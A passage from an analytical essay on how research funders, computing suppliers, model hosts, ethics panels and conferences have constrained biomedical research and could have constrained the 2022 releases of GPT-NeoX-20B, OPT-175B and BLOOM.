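Rumours spread among blood specialists and reached NIH. A bioethicist there telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. An NIH committee completed its report in May 1981, NIH told UCLA of its decision in January 1982, and the Departmental Appeals Board upheld that decision in August, more than two years after the treatments.

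NIH withheld $162,283, the next payment on Cline's grant for gene transfer in mice. The grant application had proposed no experiments on people and no recombinant DNA. Cline had paid for the trials abroad partly with money from non-federal sources that UCLA administered. But the university's assurance covered research on people by its staff, and NIH could penalise him through a different project. NIH also placed conditions on his other grants and required its reviewers to consider the report on the case when he applied for new ones. Cook-Deegan writes that NIH ended several grants, but the Departmental Appeals Board recorded only one that NIH stopped paying.

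Cline gave up his post as head of his department, and Cook-Deegan judges that the harm to his reputation was the main penalty. Cook-Deegan also calls the punishment "swift and fair". It seems fair, but it came eighteen months after the experiments, which is hardly swift. Colleagues and journalists had damaged Cline's standing before the funder acted.

### Duke, 1999

Federal officials visited Duke University Medical Center in December 1998. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) called the visit routine, but Michael Carome, who led the federal office's compliance work at the time, later said that several allegations had prompted it. The officials found that the IRB sometimes met without enough members for a valid vote, kept inconsistent records and did not seriously review studies already under way. Two of its members ran the university's grants office, so they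 had an interest in approving research that brought in money.

OPRR asked for a plan to correct this and rejected the two that Duke sent, in February and April. On 10 May 1999 it barred the medical center from enrolling new people in research, which halted about 2,000 studies. A 12-member task force produced an acceptable plan within days, and OPRR lifted the ban on 14 May. Duke had to create a second IRB, report every three months and re-review the projects that the board had approved at several earlier meetings.

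The suspension achieved in four days what five months of letters had not. One researcher, Redford Williams, told the student newspaper that he wished the office had said "do this now-or else" at the start. The suspension also disrupted treatment for patients. A cardiologist sent home a man with chest pains on the first day of an experimental treatment that might have helped him.

### Johns Hopkins, 2001

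Ellen Roche was a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. She inhaled a chemical called hexamethonium, fell ill and was in intensive care within five days, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002). She died on 2 June 2001. Federal officials inspected Hopkins from 16 to 18 July, and the next day they suspended its assurance.

In its suspension letter, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) listed failures by both the researchers and the IRB. Before the study was approved, neither had found that the chemical could damage lungs, which ordinary database searches and recent textbooks would have shown. The bottle was labelled for laboratory use only. The first volunteer to inhale the chemical coughed and was short of breath for eight days, and the researchers gave it to others before those symptoms had cleared and before they told the board.

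The office also found that Hopkins's boards did not discuss most new studies at a meeting, because a small group of members reviewed them beforehand. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings.

Hopkins had received $301 million in federal research money the year before, more than any other medical school. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that the suspension affected about 2,400 studies. The school called it "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous" (News On 6, *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*), but sent a plan on 21 July, and the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) restored the assurance the following day.

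Many studies stayed suspended for longer. Studies could restart if a full board had properly approved them in the previous year, or if they were low-risk and eligible for expedited review. The others had to wait until a board had discussed and approved them at a meeting. Hopkins also had to send monthly progress reports.

The office had warned Hopkins in October 2000 that its reviews of continuing studies needed to be substantive. Hopkins replied that December, but the office had still not answered in July 2001, after Roche's death. The office later explained that it had not learned from the documents how rarely the full boards discussed new research, and found out only by interviewing members and listening to recordings of meetings.

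### How often the government uses the power

The cases differ in who noticed the problem and how fast anything happened:

| Case | Who found the problem | Penalty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 1977 | A reporter | None | Nearly eight months from learning that the plasmid was uncertified to public disclosure |
| Thomas, 1977 | A campaign group | Some grants held up, though investigators cleared him | Five months |
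| Cline, 1980 | Colleagues, then a newspaper | One payment withheld and conditions on other grants | Eighteen months to the decision |
| Duke, 1999 | Federal inspectors | No new participants in about 2,000 studies | Five months from inspection to ban, which lasted four days |
| Johns Hopkins, 2001 | Inspectors, after a volunteer died | Most federally funded research on people suspended | Under seven weeks from the death to the suspension, which lasted three days for some studies |

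Duke was the only case in which inspectors found the problem without being prompted by a death or press report, and even there someone seems to have complained first. A funder that relies on institutions to supervise themselves also relies on them to report their own failures, which neither UCSF nor Cline did promptly.

In the months before the Duke ban, the same office had halted research at Rush Presbyterian in Chicago and at a veterans' hospital in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Suspends Clinical Research at Duke* (1999). Black's *Research and Human Subjects* adds the University of Alabama at Birmingham and Virginia Commonwealth University. Johnson, on a personal website, cites a count of eight institutions between the autumn of 1998 and the summer of 2001, a second-hand figure that is consistent with the institutions named here. Eight suspensions were enough to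 frighten hospital directors, but they affected only a tiny share of the institutions that did research on people.

The risk of a shutdown was much higher when inspectors came because of a suspected problem. Ernest Prentice, a university official who advised the federal office, told PBS that he had been on ten such visits and that one in five had ended in a shutdown. Ten visits by one consultant are too few to give a reliable rate. Routine visits were still rare in 2023. At the pace government auditors found, the federal office would need more than 500 years to visit every IRB once.

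As of 1997, Cook-Deegan counted only two known violations of the NIH Guidelines in federally funded work, one at UCSF and one by Cline. One of the two led to a withheld payment.

### The 2025 executive order

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that uses the same power to withhold money to stop dangerous gain-of-function research. The order came a day before a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, institutions had already prepared to follow that policy.

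The order told agencies to add terms to their life-science grants requiring recipients to certify that they do not take part in dangerous gain-of-function research in foreign countries. The government may treat a grant holder's violation as a violation by their employer. The White House set the maximum penalty at immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal life-science grants. A five-year ban would be far harsher than what Duke or Hopkins faced, and it could ruin a research university.

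Another term makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word matters because the False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who obtained federal money through a material false statement. An employee who knows about the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Duke agreed in 2019 to pay $112.5 million to settle such a suit over lung research, according to Medscape Medical News' *Grants to Duke Suspended Amid Concern for Patient Safety*. The terms may therefore give laboratory staff, who are much better placed than inspectors to notice a breach, a financial reason to report one.

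NIH moved quickly at first. Elliott (2025) describes a notice of 18 June 2025 that gave institutions until 30 June to check all their research and report any project that met the new definition. That is very little time for a large university with thousands of projects. The replacement policy was due 120 days after the order, in early September 2025 (NIH, *News & Announcements*), but it is dated 20 July 2026.

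Under that policy, institutions must have a review body for this research and a responsible official, and must train researchers every year. A government-wide panel independent of the funding agencies will assess borderline projects. According to Mondaq, the penalties include the five-year ban and possible False Claims Act liability. Agencies have up to 120 days to issue detailed instructions, so some may not appear until mid-November 2026.

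The clearest effect so far has been on projects already running. The government suspended 40 of them in 2025 because they might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and they remain suspended under the new policy, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some involved antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

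None of this seems to have been punishment for breaking the rules. NIH had approved and paid for the projects, and the government then changed its mind about what it wanted to fund. Funders can stop work quickly because they don't need to find anyone at fault, but obeying the rules gives researchers little protection if the rules may change halfway through a grant.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of such research, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

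### Paperwork instead of safety

Gronvall's complaint is a form of an older objection, that institutions afraid of losing their funding will protect themselves instead of the public. They may refuse useful studies or put their effort into records that an inspector will check. Ralph Snyderman, who ran Duke's medical center, said after the suspension that most clinical organisations were confused about the documentation required. Duke Health reported that he and the dean of Duke's medical school argued in *Science* in January 2000 for simpler federal oversight. They had an obvious interest in simpler oversight, but the objection doesn't depend on their testimony.

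The UCSF and Cline cases are better evidence. Ullrich repeated his experiment with a certified plasmid that Cook-Deegan calls "technically inferior and less safe" than the one he had destroyed. Following the rules made the experiment slightly riskier, although NIH could not yet know which plasmid was safer because the data on pBR322 arrived only that May.

Cline's original proposal had the same problem. To avoid review by UCLA's biosafety committee in addition to its IRB, he and his colleagues offered to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. The change made sense only as a way to avoid that review. Cook-Deegan argues that the fragments were probably less likely to help patients and could have introduced a new danger, because cells tend to take up many copies of loose fragments and may not regulate them.

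Hopkins is harder to classify. Complete minutes would not have saved Ellen Roche, but if the board had discussed each study at a meeting, its members would have had more chances to ask whether the chemical had harmed anyone before. The federal office treated the failure to meet as a failure to protect research subjects, not just a record-keeping failure, and that seems fair.

### When the money comes from somewhere else

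Private money weakens the threat of withholding government funds because an institution with less to lose has less reason to obey. This happened with research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Under its own regulations, the federal government could pay for such research only if a national ethics board had reviewed it. The board lost its budget and closed in 1980, and nobody replaced it. Researchers continued in private clinics, funded by patients' fees and donations. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices. Cook-Deegan writes that the government could not even monitor the research.

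The 2026 policy could have the same problem. A funder can set conditions only on work it is willing to fund. If it refuses to fund a kind of experiment, scientists may abandon it, which is presumably the aim, or do it somewhere that doesn't depend on the funder's grants. The second outcome is less likely for dangerous virology than it was for IVF, because IVF had paying patients and dangerous virology mostly does not. Language model developers had investors and customers, so their position was closer to that of the IVF clinics.

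Private money gives a researcher less protection from federal rules when his institution also depends on federal grants. Cline's non-federal funds did not protect him, because UCLA had a great deal of federal money to lose. The Hopkins suspension was narrower and did not cover privately sponsored trials, according to BioCentury's *HHS sanctions Johns Hopkins* (2001), although the university also agreed to suspend studies that the Food and Drug Administration regulated. The threat of losing federal money probably weakens as the federal share of a university's income falls, and fails completely only at an institution that takes no federal money.

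### Does a rare penalty mean that the threat works?

Defenders of funder leverage can reply that a short list of penalties is a sign of success, because universities that fear losing their grants will commit few breaches. Cook-Deegan believes that the limits on recombinant DNA work and on research with people were mostly respected, and he notes that Thomas obeyed rules he thought pointless. But he attributes this mostly to motives other than the fear of losing grants, including concern about the hazards, professional norms and fear that a scandal would bring legislation.

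Some evidence suggests that punishing one institution affects others. *Duke research ban echoes around U.S* (Duke Chronicle, 1999) reported that Stanford reviewed its own record-keeping after the Duke suspension. Carome said the action had made institutions more aware of the need for adequate programmes. The Duke ban also shows that an institution moves quickly once it is caught, though two years later Hopkins's boards were still not discussing most studies.

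A rough calculation suggests that the fear is not mainly about expected financial loss. With three or four routine inspections a year among 2,300 boards, a given board has about a 0.15 per cent chance of getting one each year. Even if every inspection cost a university like Hopkins a full year of its $301 million, the expected loss would be about $450,000 a year. The real figure would be much smaller, because most inspections do not end in a suspension and the suspension at Hopkins lasted days. But an inspection is much more likely after a death or a complaint, and a university president may care more about headlines and patients turned away than about the average loss.

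The main problem with the reply is that penalties would also be rare if the government rarely looked. Before July 2001 Hopkins would have counted as a success for the system. It had a valid assurance, written procedures and committed staff, and the federal office had read its paperwork and missed the worst fault. Nobody knows how many other institutions were in the same state. Improvement after a suspension may not last, either. In 2018, nearly twenty years after its suspension, Duke was in trouble with NIH again, and Carome told Medscape Medical News that the circumstances were "really reminiscent" of those he had seen there in 1998 and 1999.

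Privately funded IVF research clearly continued where federal funders had no say. It is less clear whether the threat of losing federal money makes funded research safer. Nobody seems to have compared injuries to participants before and after the suspensions of 1998 to 2001, or between institutions that depended heavily on federal money and those that did not. Regular inspections of randomly chosen boards would help by showing how many of the institutions that had drawn no complaints were following the rules.

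## Who could have stopped a language model release in 2022

Most developers of large language models had no government grant to lose, but other organisations could still have hindered a release. Developers need computers to train a model and somewhere to store its files, and they often get both from outside suppliers. Three releases from 2022 show how much those suppliers could have done. The volunteer group EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B in February, Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May, and the BigScience project published BLOOM in July.

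### GPT-NeoX-20B

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes EleutherAI's model with 20 billion weights, which was, to the team's knowledge, the largest of its kind that anyone could download. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, supplied the 96 graphics processors that trained it. The paper names no grant or other funder, and the team could not afford to run all its tests on GPT-3, which OpenAI charged people to use.

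They also mention no condition that CoreWeave placed on the release. The company probably welcomed the release, since people who download a large model need processors to run it.

EleutherAI published the weights under a permissive licence, with a download link on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also published snapshots of the model saved every 1,000 training steps, so that researchers could study how its abilities developed.

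Five outside researchers, including John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, both of OpenAI, commented on drafts of the paper, but this gave them no say over the release. Black and colleagues made that decision themselves and called the release the paper's most important contribution.

EleutherAI gave two main reasons for publishing its model's weights. Researchers who study the ethics and safety of language models need models to study, and it cited several papers that earlier public releases had made possible. It also argued that the companies and governments able to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than a random individual is. That may be true of any one individual, but publishing the weights gives the model to a very large number of people. An outside reviewer might have raised this objection, but EleutherAI did not need a reviewer's approval.

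### OPT-175B

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 in size and performance. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was trained on 992 graphics processors but does not say who owned them. Later in the month the paper came out, Microsoft said that Meta had used its Azure cloud service. Meta itself paid for the work.

Meta let anyone download the versions of OPT with up to 66 billion weights. It gave the largest model only to qualified applicants, such as academics and researchers in government, civil society or industry laboratories. *μ-MoE* (2025), a paper on running language models more efficiently, lists a Hugging Face address for every OPT model except the largest, which suggests that Hugging Face stored the smaller models and Meta distributed the largest itself.

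The licence for all the models prohibited commercial use. Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before companies built products on it. They said they were following recommendations from the Partnership on AI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which they took as a reason to disclose more. They published their code and a daily training log.

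In Meta's own tests, OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and it favoured stereotypes more than GPT-3 did in most of the categories tested. Meta's researchers knew of methods for reducing such behaviour but did not apply them, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. An outside board might have accepted that decision for a model available only to researchers, or it might have asked for the fixes before release.

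The paper credits two of its authors, Mona Diab and Susan Zhang, with "responsible AI conduct". Zhang also planned the project and helped train the model. Under IRB rules, someone in her position could have answered a board's questions but could not have voted. The team did consult outsiders, and the paper thanks Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford for discussions about responsible release.

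Liang and colleagues proposed their review board two weeks after Meta announced the model. Meta's application process was already close to their proposal, except that Meta alone judged the applicants.

The team also filled in a standard questionnaire about their training data, with questions on whether the people in the data knew it was being collected and whether they had consented. The team answered "N/A" to both, although the data included Reddit conversations. These are among the first questions an IRB asks about a study it does review.

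### BLOOM

BLOOM came closest to the biomedical arrangement because a public body provided the computing. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli et al., 2022) traces the project to conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 among Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI, the French public agency for supercomputing, owns the Jean Zay supercomputer. IDRIS, a computing centre that belongs to the national research organisation CNRS, runs it.

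The project began as a request for time on that machine, emphasising openness, inclusion and responsibility. GENCI granted the request. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), training took about three and a half months on 384 processors and used more than a million hours of computing.

Neither Akiki and colleagues nor Le Scao and colleagues mention any condition from GENCI or IDRIS about whether or how to publish BigScience's model, such as an independent review. Participants wrote both accounts, so only the terms of the grant could settle whether there was a condition. If there was one, it may well have favoured release, since public computing centres often expect users to publish results. BigScience's stated goal was to release a large model publicly, and GENCI knew this when it provided the computers.

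GENCI would also have been an awkward choice to judge the release. Requena and Lavallée had helped to start the project, and Le Scao and colleagues list both among the contributors to its engineering. Officials of the French funder and the computing centre had therefore worked on the project themselves, which made the tie closer than the one between NIH and its old enforcement office.

The computing grant affected the project's ethics work mainly by hurrying it. Akiki and colleagues explain that decisions about how to govern the training data should have come before anyone collected it. The project had a fixed period on the supercomputer, so its members had to do much of this work at the same time, with what they call "more or less success". A funder that wanted a careful review would have had to allow time for one.

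BigScience had no legal entity and could not pay its contributors. Hugging Face assigned it one full-time and one part-time manager, and often stepped in when the group had to meet a deadline. The organisers decided against creating a legal entity partly because it would have taken too long. They also noted that, without one, employees of technology companies could join without much oversight from their employers. Asking managers for formal approval would have been "significantly more cumbersome". It would also have allowed those companies to refuse, though a refusal would have cost BigScience some volunteers without stopping the project.

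### BLOOM's charter and licence

BigScience's members wrote their own rules. A working group on ethical and legal scholarship, which included philosophers and lawyers, laid the basis for an ethical charter and a licence for the model. The charter's drafters met about every two weeks and exchanged written comments between meetings. Participation was low at first and rose once there was a draft. The wider project adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which left less room for debate but reached people who had no time for the meetings.

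The charter was a moral commitment to values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility. Members made decisions by consensus and were supposed to address the concerns of anyone directly affected before going ahead. In principle, this gave them more power to object than employees usually have. But they had joined a project to publish a model, so objecting to publishing at all would have meant objecting to the project itself.

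BLOOM's licence has 13 restrictions on use, which its drafters based on the charter and on the model's known limitations. It forbids, for example, impersonating others and spreading false information to harm people, two uses that OpenAI had feared for GPT-2. It also covers new models made by training BLOOM further or by copying its outputs. The source code is under a separate, ordinary open-source licence.

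Unlike an IRB's conditions, which bind researchers before they start, BLOOM's licence conditions bound other people after the release. Enforcing them required somebody to find out about a violation and be willing to act on it. BigScience could not sue anyone because it did not legally exist, so enforcement would have fallen to Hugging Face or individual contributors. The licence probably influenced companies with lawyers, but it is unlikely to have stopped an anonymous propagandist.

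### Who could have refused

The answers for the three models are fairly similar, apart from the question about funders:

| Question | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would an IRB or IBC have had a say? | No | No | No |
| Did a funder hold a condition it could enforce? | No separate funder named | No, Meta paid for it | GENCI could have set one, but no condition on release is known |
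| Could the supplier of computing have refused? | Yes, CoreWeave | Yes, Microsoft, but Meta had other computers | Yes, GENCI and IDRIS |
| Could the host have removed the model? | Yes, but not the copies | Meta could refuse applicants; Hugging Face could remove the smaller versions | Yes, Hugging Face, but not the copies |

No institutional biosafety committee would have had authority over these releases, because none of the projects handled organisms or DNA. Institutional review boards would have declined to review them, because training a model on public text does not meet the regulatory definition of human subjects research. GPT-NeoX-20B's training data did include private e-mails of Enron staff, but these had been public for years.

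The French committees that approve research on people could not have stopped a release either, because they deal with biological and medical studies. The part of BigScience closest to research on human subjects was a survey of its own members, which 24 people answered, and an American IRB might have exempted even that.

**Funders.** EleutherAI had a supplier but apparently no funder, and Meta was spending its own money. GENCI could have written a condition into its grant to BigScience and stopped the computing if BigScience had broken it. GENCI would have had less power after training ended, because BigScience's members then had a finished model and no longer needed the machine.

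After that, GENCI could still have refused the same people further computing time, much as NIH penalised Martin Cline through his other grants. This would have worried French laboratories that rely on Jean Zay, but it would have mattered much less to the volunteers from the other 37 countries, and any of them who had a copy of the weights could have published it.

Suppliers of computing had the most power of any organisations outside the projects, since nobody can train a large model without processors, but they had to use it early. Projects save copies of their models throughout training, and BigScience did so every three hours. A supplier that withdrew near the end would therefore have left the developers with a nearly finished model, provided they had kept a copy elsewhere.

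How much a refusal mattered also depended on how easily the developer could go elsewhere. EleutherAI needed only 96 processors and might have found another sponsor. BigScience needed four times as many, free of charge, for months, and would probably have struggled to replace GENCI. Meta would have had the least trouble, because in January 2022 it announced its own supercomputer with about 6,000 processors of the same type.

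A website that hosts a model can delete it or block downloads. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had made by training an earlier EleutherAI model on posts from an abusive forum. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies. Hugging Face could choose to block or keep GPT-4chan without any board's permission. If it had considered blocking BLOOM, it would have been judging a project that it led.

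Meta kept more control over the full OPT-175B because each applicant needed its approval. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) considers such approval unreliable for downloadable files because researchers share with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this sharing. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, still thinks approval is worth requiring because it makes sharing harder. Staged releases can leak too. Solaiman gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer offered a hosted version before it published the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

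### What one refusal would have changed

If CoreWeave had turned EleutherAI away, anyone could still have downloaded an earlier Meta model with 13 billion weights. Black and colleagues compared that model with EleutherAI's on 32 tests, and EleutherAI's did better on 22, worse on four and about the same on six. So the refusal would have made a difference for only about three months, until Meta published an OPT model with 30 billion weights.

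If Meta had decided against releasing OPT-175B, anyone could still have downloaded BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, two months later without applying for access. If GENCI had refused BigScience the computing time to train BLOOM, researchers could still have applied for OPT-175B, and anyone could have downloaded Yandex's 100-billion-parameter model.

BLOOM and OPT were not interchangeable. BigScience trained BLOOM on 46 human languages, whereas OPT's training text was mostly English, and Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM was better than OPT at summarising text in several languages. Stopping BLOOM's release would therefore have done little to hinder someone who wanted to write English spam. It would have hindered researchers working in Hindi or Vietnamese much more, along with anyone hoping to write propaganda in those languages.

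A refusal binds only one group unless the others have agreed to respect it. The biologists of 1974 had such an agreement, but AI developers had none. Solaiman noted in 2023 that no standards body existed for releases. She also cited a survey in which only about half of language processing researchers thought professionals should be responsible for later misuse of a system they had made public.

Liang and colleagues thank people from all three projects for comments on the review board proposal: Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Susan Zhang of Meta and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face. Even if all three projects had joined the board, its design would have suited only OPT-175B, because only that model had applicants to assess.

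EleutherAI's decision in late 2020 to publish the Pile, a collection of text for training language models, may have affected more models than any of these refusals would have. EleutherAI used the Pile for GPT-NeoX-20B, Meta used parts of it for OPT, and according to Black and colleagues, AI21 used it for its large 2021 model. A board that reviewed only finished models would not have considered the Pile. Withholding it would have slowed these developers somewhat, though Meta and AI21 could have collected their own text, as BigScience did.

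Few companies could have refused more than one of these developers. Nvidia made the processors for all three models, but it could not tell from a sale what a buyer would train. Hugging Face stored BLOOM and the smaller OPT models, but a developer it turned away could have put the files on another site.

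## What has been used in place of grants

Few of the companies that supplied AI developers in 2022 could have delayed a release for long, and none had a duty to try. Universities, conferences and governments have looked for other ways to make developers answer to outsiders, some as early as 2020, and most of these require developers to explain themselves. As of early December 2026, no general rule in the United States or the European Union required developers to get outside approval before releasing a language model. The European Commission can order a model off the market after its release, and China comes closest to requiring approval beforehand.

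### Stanford's condition on its own grants

Stanford's ESR copied the part of the biomedical system that AI lacked, which was funding that could be withheld. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, awards large team grants and small seed grants through separate competitions. Bernstein and colleagues report that each applicant adds a statement of a page or more on the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The applicant must also name principles that would reduce those risks and explain how the project follows them. The ESR added this requirement after early applicants used their statements to argue that the risks were unlikely.

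HAI first selects proposals on scientific merit and sends only those to the ESR. At least two faculty members read each one, usually one from the project's field and one from another. They score their concern from 1 to 5, and applicants never see the scores. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases, then clears each proposal or asks the researchers to respond. HAI pays once the review is finished.

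The panel could advise HAI not to fund a project, but HAI kept the final decision, as a developer would have under the board that Liang and colleagues proposed. Unlike that board, the ESR was mandatory. In the first year the panel asked for a response on all six large projects and on ten of the 35 seed projects, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, so HAI did not have to decide whether to overrule a refusal.

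Researchers on one large project planned an AI tutor, and the panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers. The panel also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might learn to concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutor for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it with diverse groups of students.

The panel was more lenient with a seed project on analysing satellite-type images for environmental purposes. The researchers had acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had better data. The panel replied that acknowledging possible misuse did nothing to prevent it, but cleared the project without asking for an answer. A third team, developing a way to detect stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every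 paper. Like release review, that promise addressed what others might later do with the technology, but it relied entirely on persuasion.

### Did the ESR change anything?

The figure most often quoted in the ESR's favour is that 58 per cent of researchers said it had influenced the design of their project. The survey covered only the seed grants, not the six large projects, which had the most contact with the panel. Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects replied. If the ESR had influenced none of the other 12, the share would be roughly 38 per cent.

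In interviews with grantees from 15 projects, four people could name something concrete they had changed, and two of them described large changes. One engineer said the team might turn a study of buildings and well-being into a study of privacy. Six others expected some effect later, and five reported no change. One grantee had already collected the data that worried the panel, a problem the ESR was supposed to avoid by reviewing projects early.

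Self-reports are weak evidence here. The researchers had just received money from the programme they were asked about, and "influenced the design" is vague. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that some people applied because they liked the idea of the ESR. The team had also designed the process it was evaluating, although outside researchers conducted the interviews. The study had no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review.

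A count of the panel's comments is more convincing. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. This shows that a second reader notices risks that applicants leave out, but not that the review prevented any harm. Applicants also needed help with the task, since in 14 of the 35 statements they discussed matters that belong to an IRB, such as the consent of participants.

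A British public funder had less success with an earlier experiment, in which it asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, social and other risks of their work, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). Very few applicants addressed the environment, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about things like laboratory safety. Those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields, which is roughly what the ESR's panel provides.

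By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. Its staff and founders had coded every review and found that bias came up in 80 per cent of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. One team was building software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The team consulted officials and companies, found the guidance inadequate and came back for more help, so the ESR began work on a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

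The letter gives no count of projects that the panel opposed or that broke their commitments. The McCoy Ethics Center, which runs the ESR at Stanford, has described evaluation as ongoing and the early results as promising, again based on interviews. There does not seem to be an independent follow-up of what the funded projects built. It would take fairly little work, since the ESR already planned to look at each project again when the researchers filed their annual grant report.

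The founders wanted the process to spread. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Margaret Levi called it "more of a collaborative than a compliance model". David Magnus, a bioethicist, said the biggest challenge was scale, since reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000. In a later interview with Slack (2023), *How to regulate AI?*, Magnus suggested that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) attach conditions to the AI research it funds. He liked funders as regulators because they can change their policies quickly. In its letter, the ESR asked the NSF to weigh the harm proposals might do as well as the good.

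Even a national version would miss most language models, because companies pay for them. The ESR's 160 proposals averaged about $420,000 each, well short of the cost of the computing time that BigScience needed for BLOOM. It could also miss cheap projects, since a research group can usually find the few hundred dollars that Alpaca cost without competing for a grant.

Some companies have set up their own review bodies. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which dates from 2019, alongside Microsoft's programme and the ESR. The company bodies matter most for studies that involve people. A company can also change its own committee or even close it, which a Stanford researcher cannot do to the ESR.

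### Conferences and the power to refuse a paper

Machine learning researchers need papers at a few leading conferences to get jobs and promotion, so these conferences have some power over researchers who have no grant. In early 2020 NeurIPS announced that every paper must discuss its broader impact, including harmful consequences. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers.

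The advisers received 13 of the more than 9,000 submitted papers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact section or removed a problematic data set. The conference had said that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. Some reviewers complained on social media that the statements were poor.

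In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist and adopted ethics guidelines. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference accepted several papers conditionally that year and rejected one on ethical grounds. Later versions of the checklist include a question about whether a paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing high-risk work, such as pretrained language models. A release board would ask nearly the same question, but NeurIPS authors may answer no if they explain why, and nobody outside the conference acts on the answer.

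Conferences differ in who reviews the ethics of papers. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) compares asking every reviewer to do it with sending flagged papers to a separate committee. With a committee, only its members need thorough training, and they can include philosophers and experts on human-subjects research, but they never see a paper that the ordinary reviewers fail to flag.

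Flags have become much more common. At ICLR, another leading conference, reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues wanted to know what happened to flagged papers that did not get in. They identified 446 that had reappeared in public and compared the old version with the new one:

| What changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
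| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

So 83 per cent did not change the research itself. In the other 17 per cent, authors made changes such as removing people's identities from data, obtaining an ethics board's approval or changing who could get the data. Some authors promised changes while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the promises after a rejection. Most new reviewers would not know, because conferences do not pass on old flags. Nishi and colleagues want authors to be required to disclose earlier flags in confidence. They also suggest an ethics check before the experiments begin, which would make a conference a little more like an IRB.

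The study probably understates the effect of flags. It leaves out abandoned projects, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, and a conference has the most power over authors whose acceptance depends on a change. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Only three of the 25 researchers invited for an interview agreed, so the study offers little evidence about motives. One of the three called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

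A conference is also badly placed to stop a release, because it reviews the work late. OpenAI put its GPT-3 paper online in May 2020 and opened its API to selected customers in June. The paper included the required section on broader impacts, and NeurIPS gave it a best paper award that December. If NeurIPS had rejected the paper, OpenAI would still have had its API customers. Developers of large models can also skip conferences altogether, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it published a technical report on GPT-4 without peer review.

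A committee that has doubts about a paper may still publish it. In 2015 researchers studied internet censorship by using thousands of people's browsers, without telling them, to test whether websites were reachable. After long debates, the committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethics. Prunkl and colleagues take this as a sign that a community's review is weak where the community has not agreed on its norms. In 2020 there were no agreed norms for releasing language models.

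### Public computers and government contracts

Governments also give researchers computing time, as France did for BLOOM, and could ask for a review in return. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF has run as a pilot since January 2024. It gives academics and others computing time, data and access to models, much of it donated by companies. In 2023 the federal task force that designed the programme recommended an ethics advisory board, criteria for screening proposals for threats to privacy and civil rights, and compulsory training. The pilot screens applications for eligibility and feasibility, but it is not known to require a review of finished models before release.

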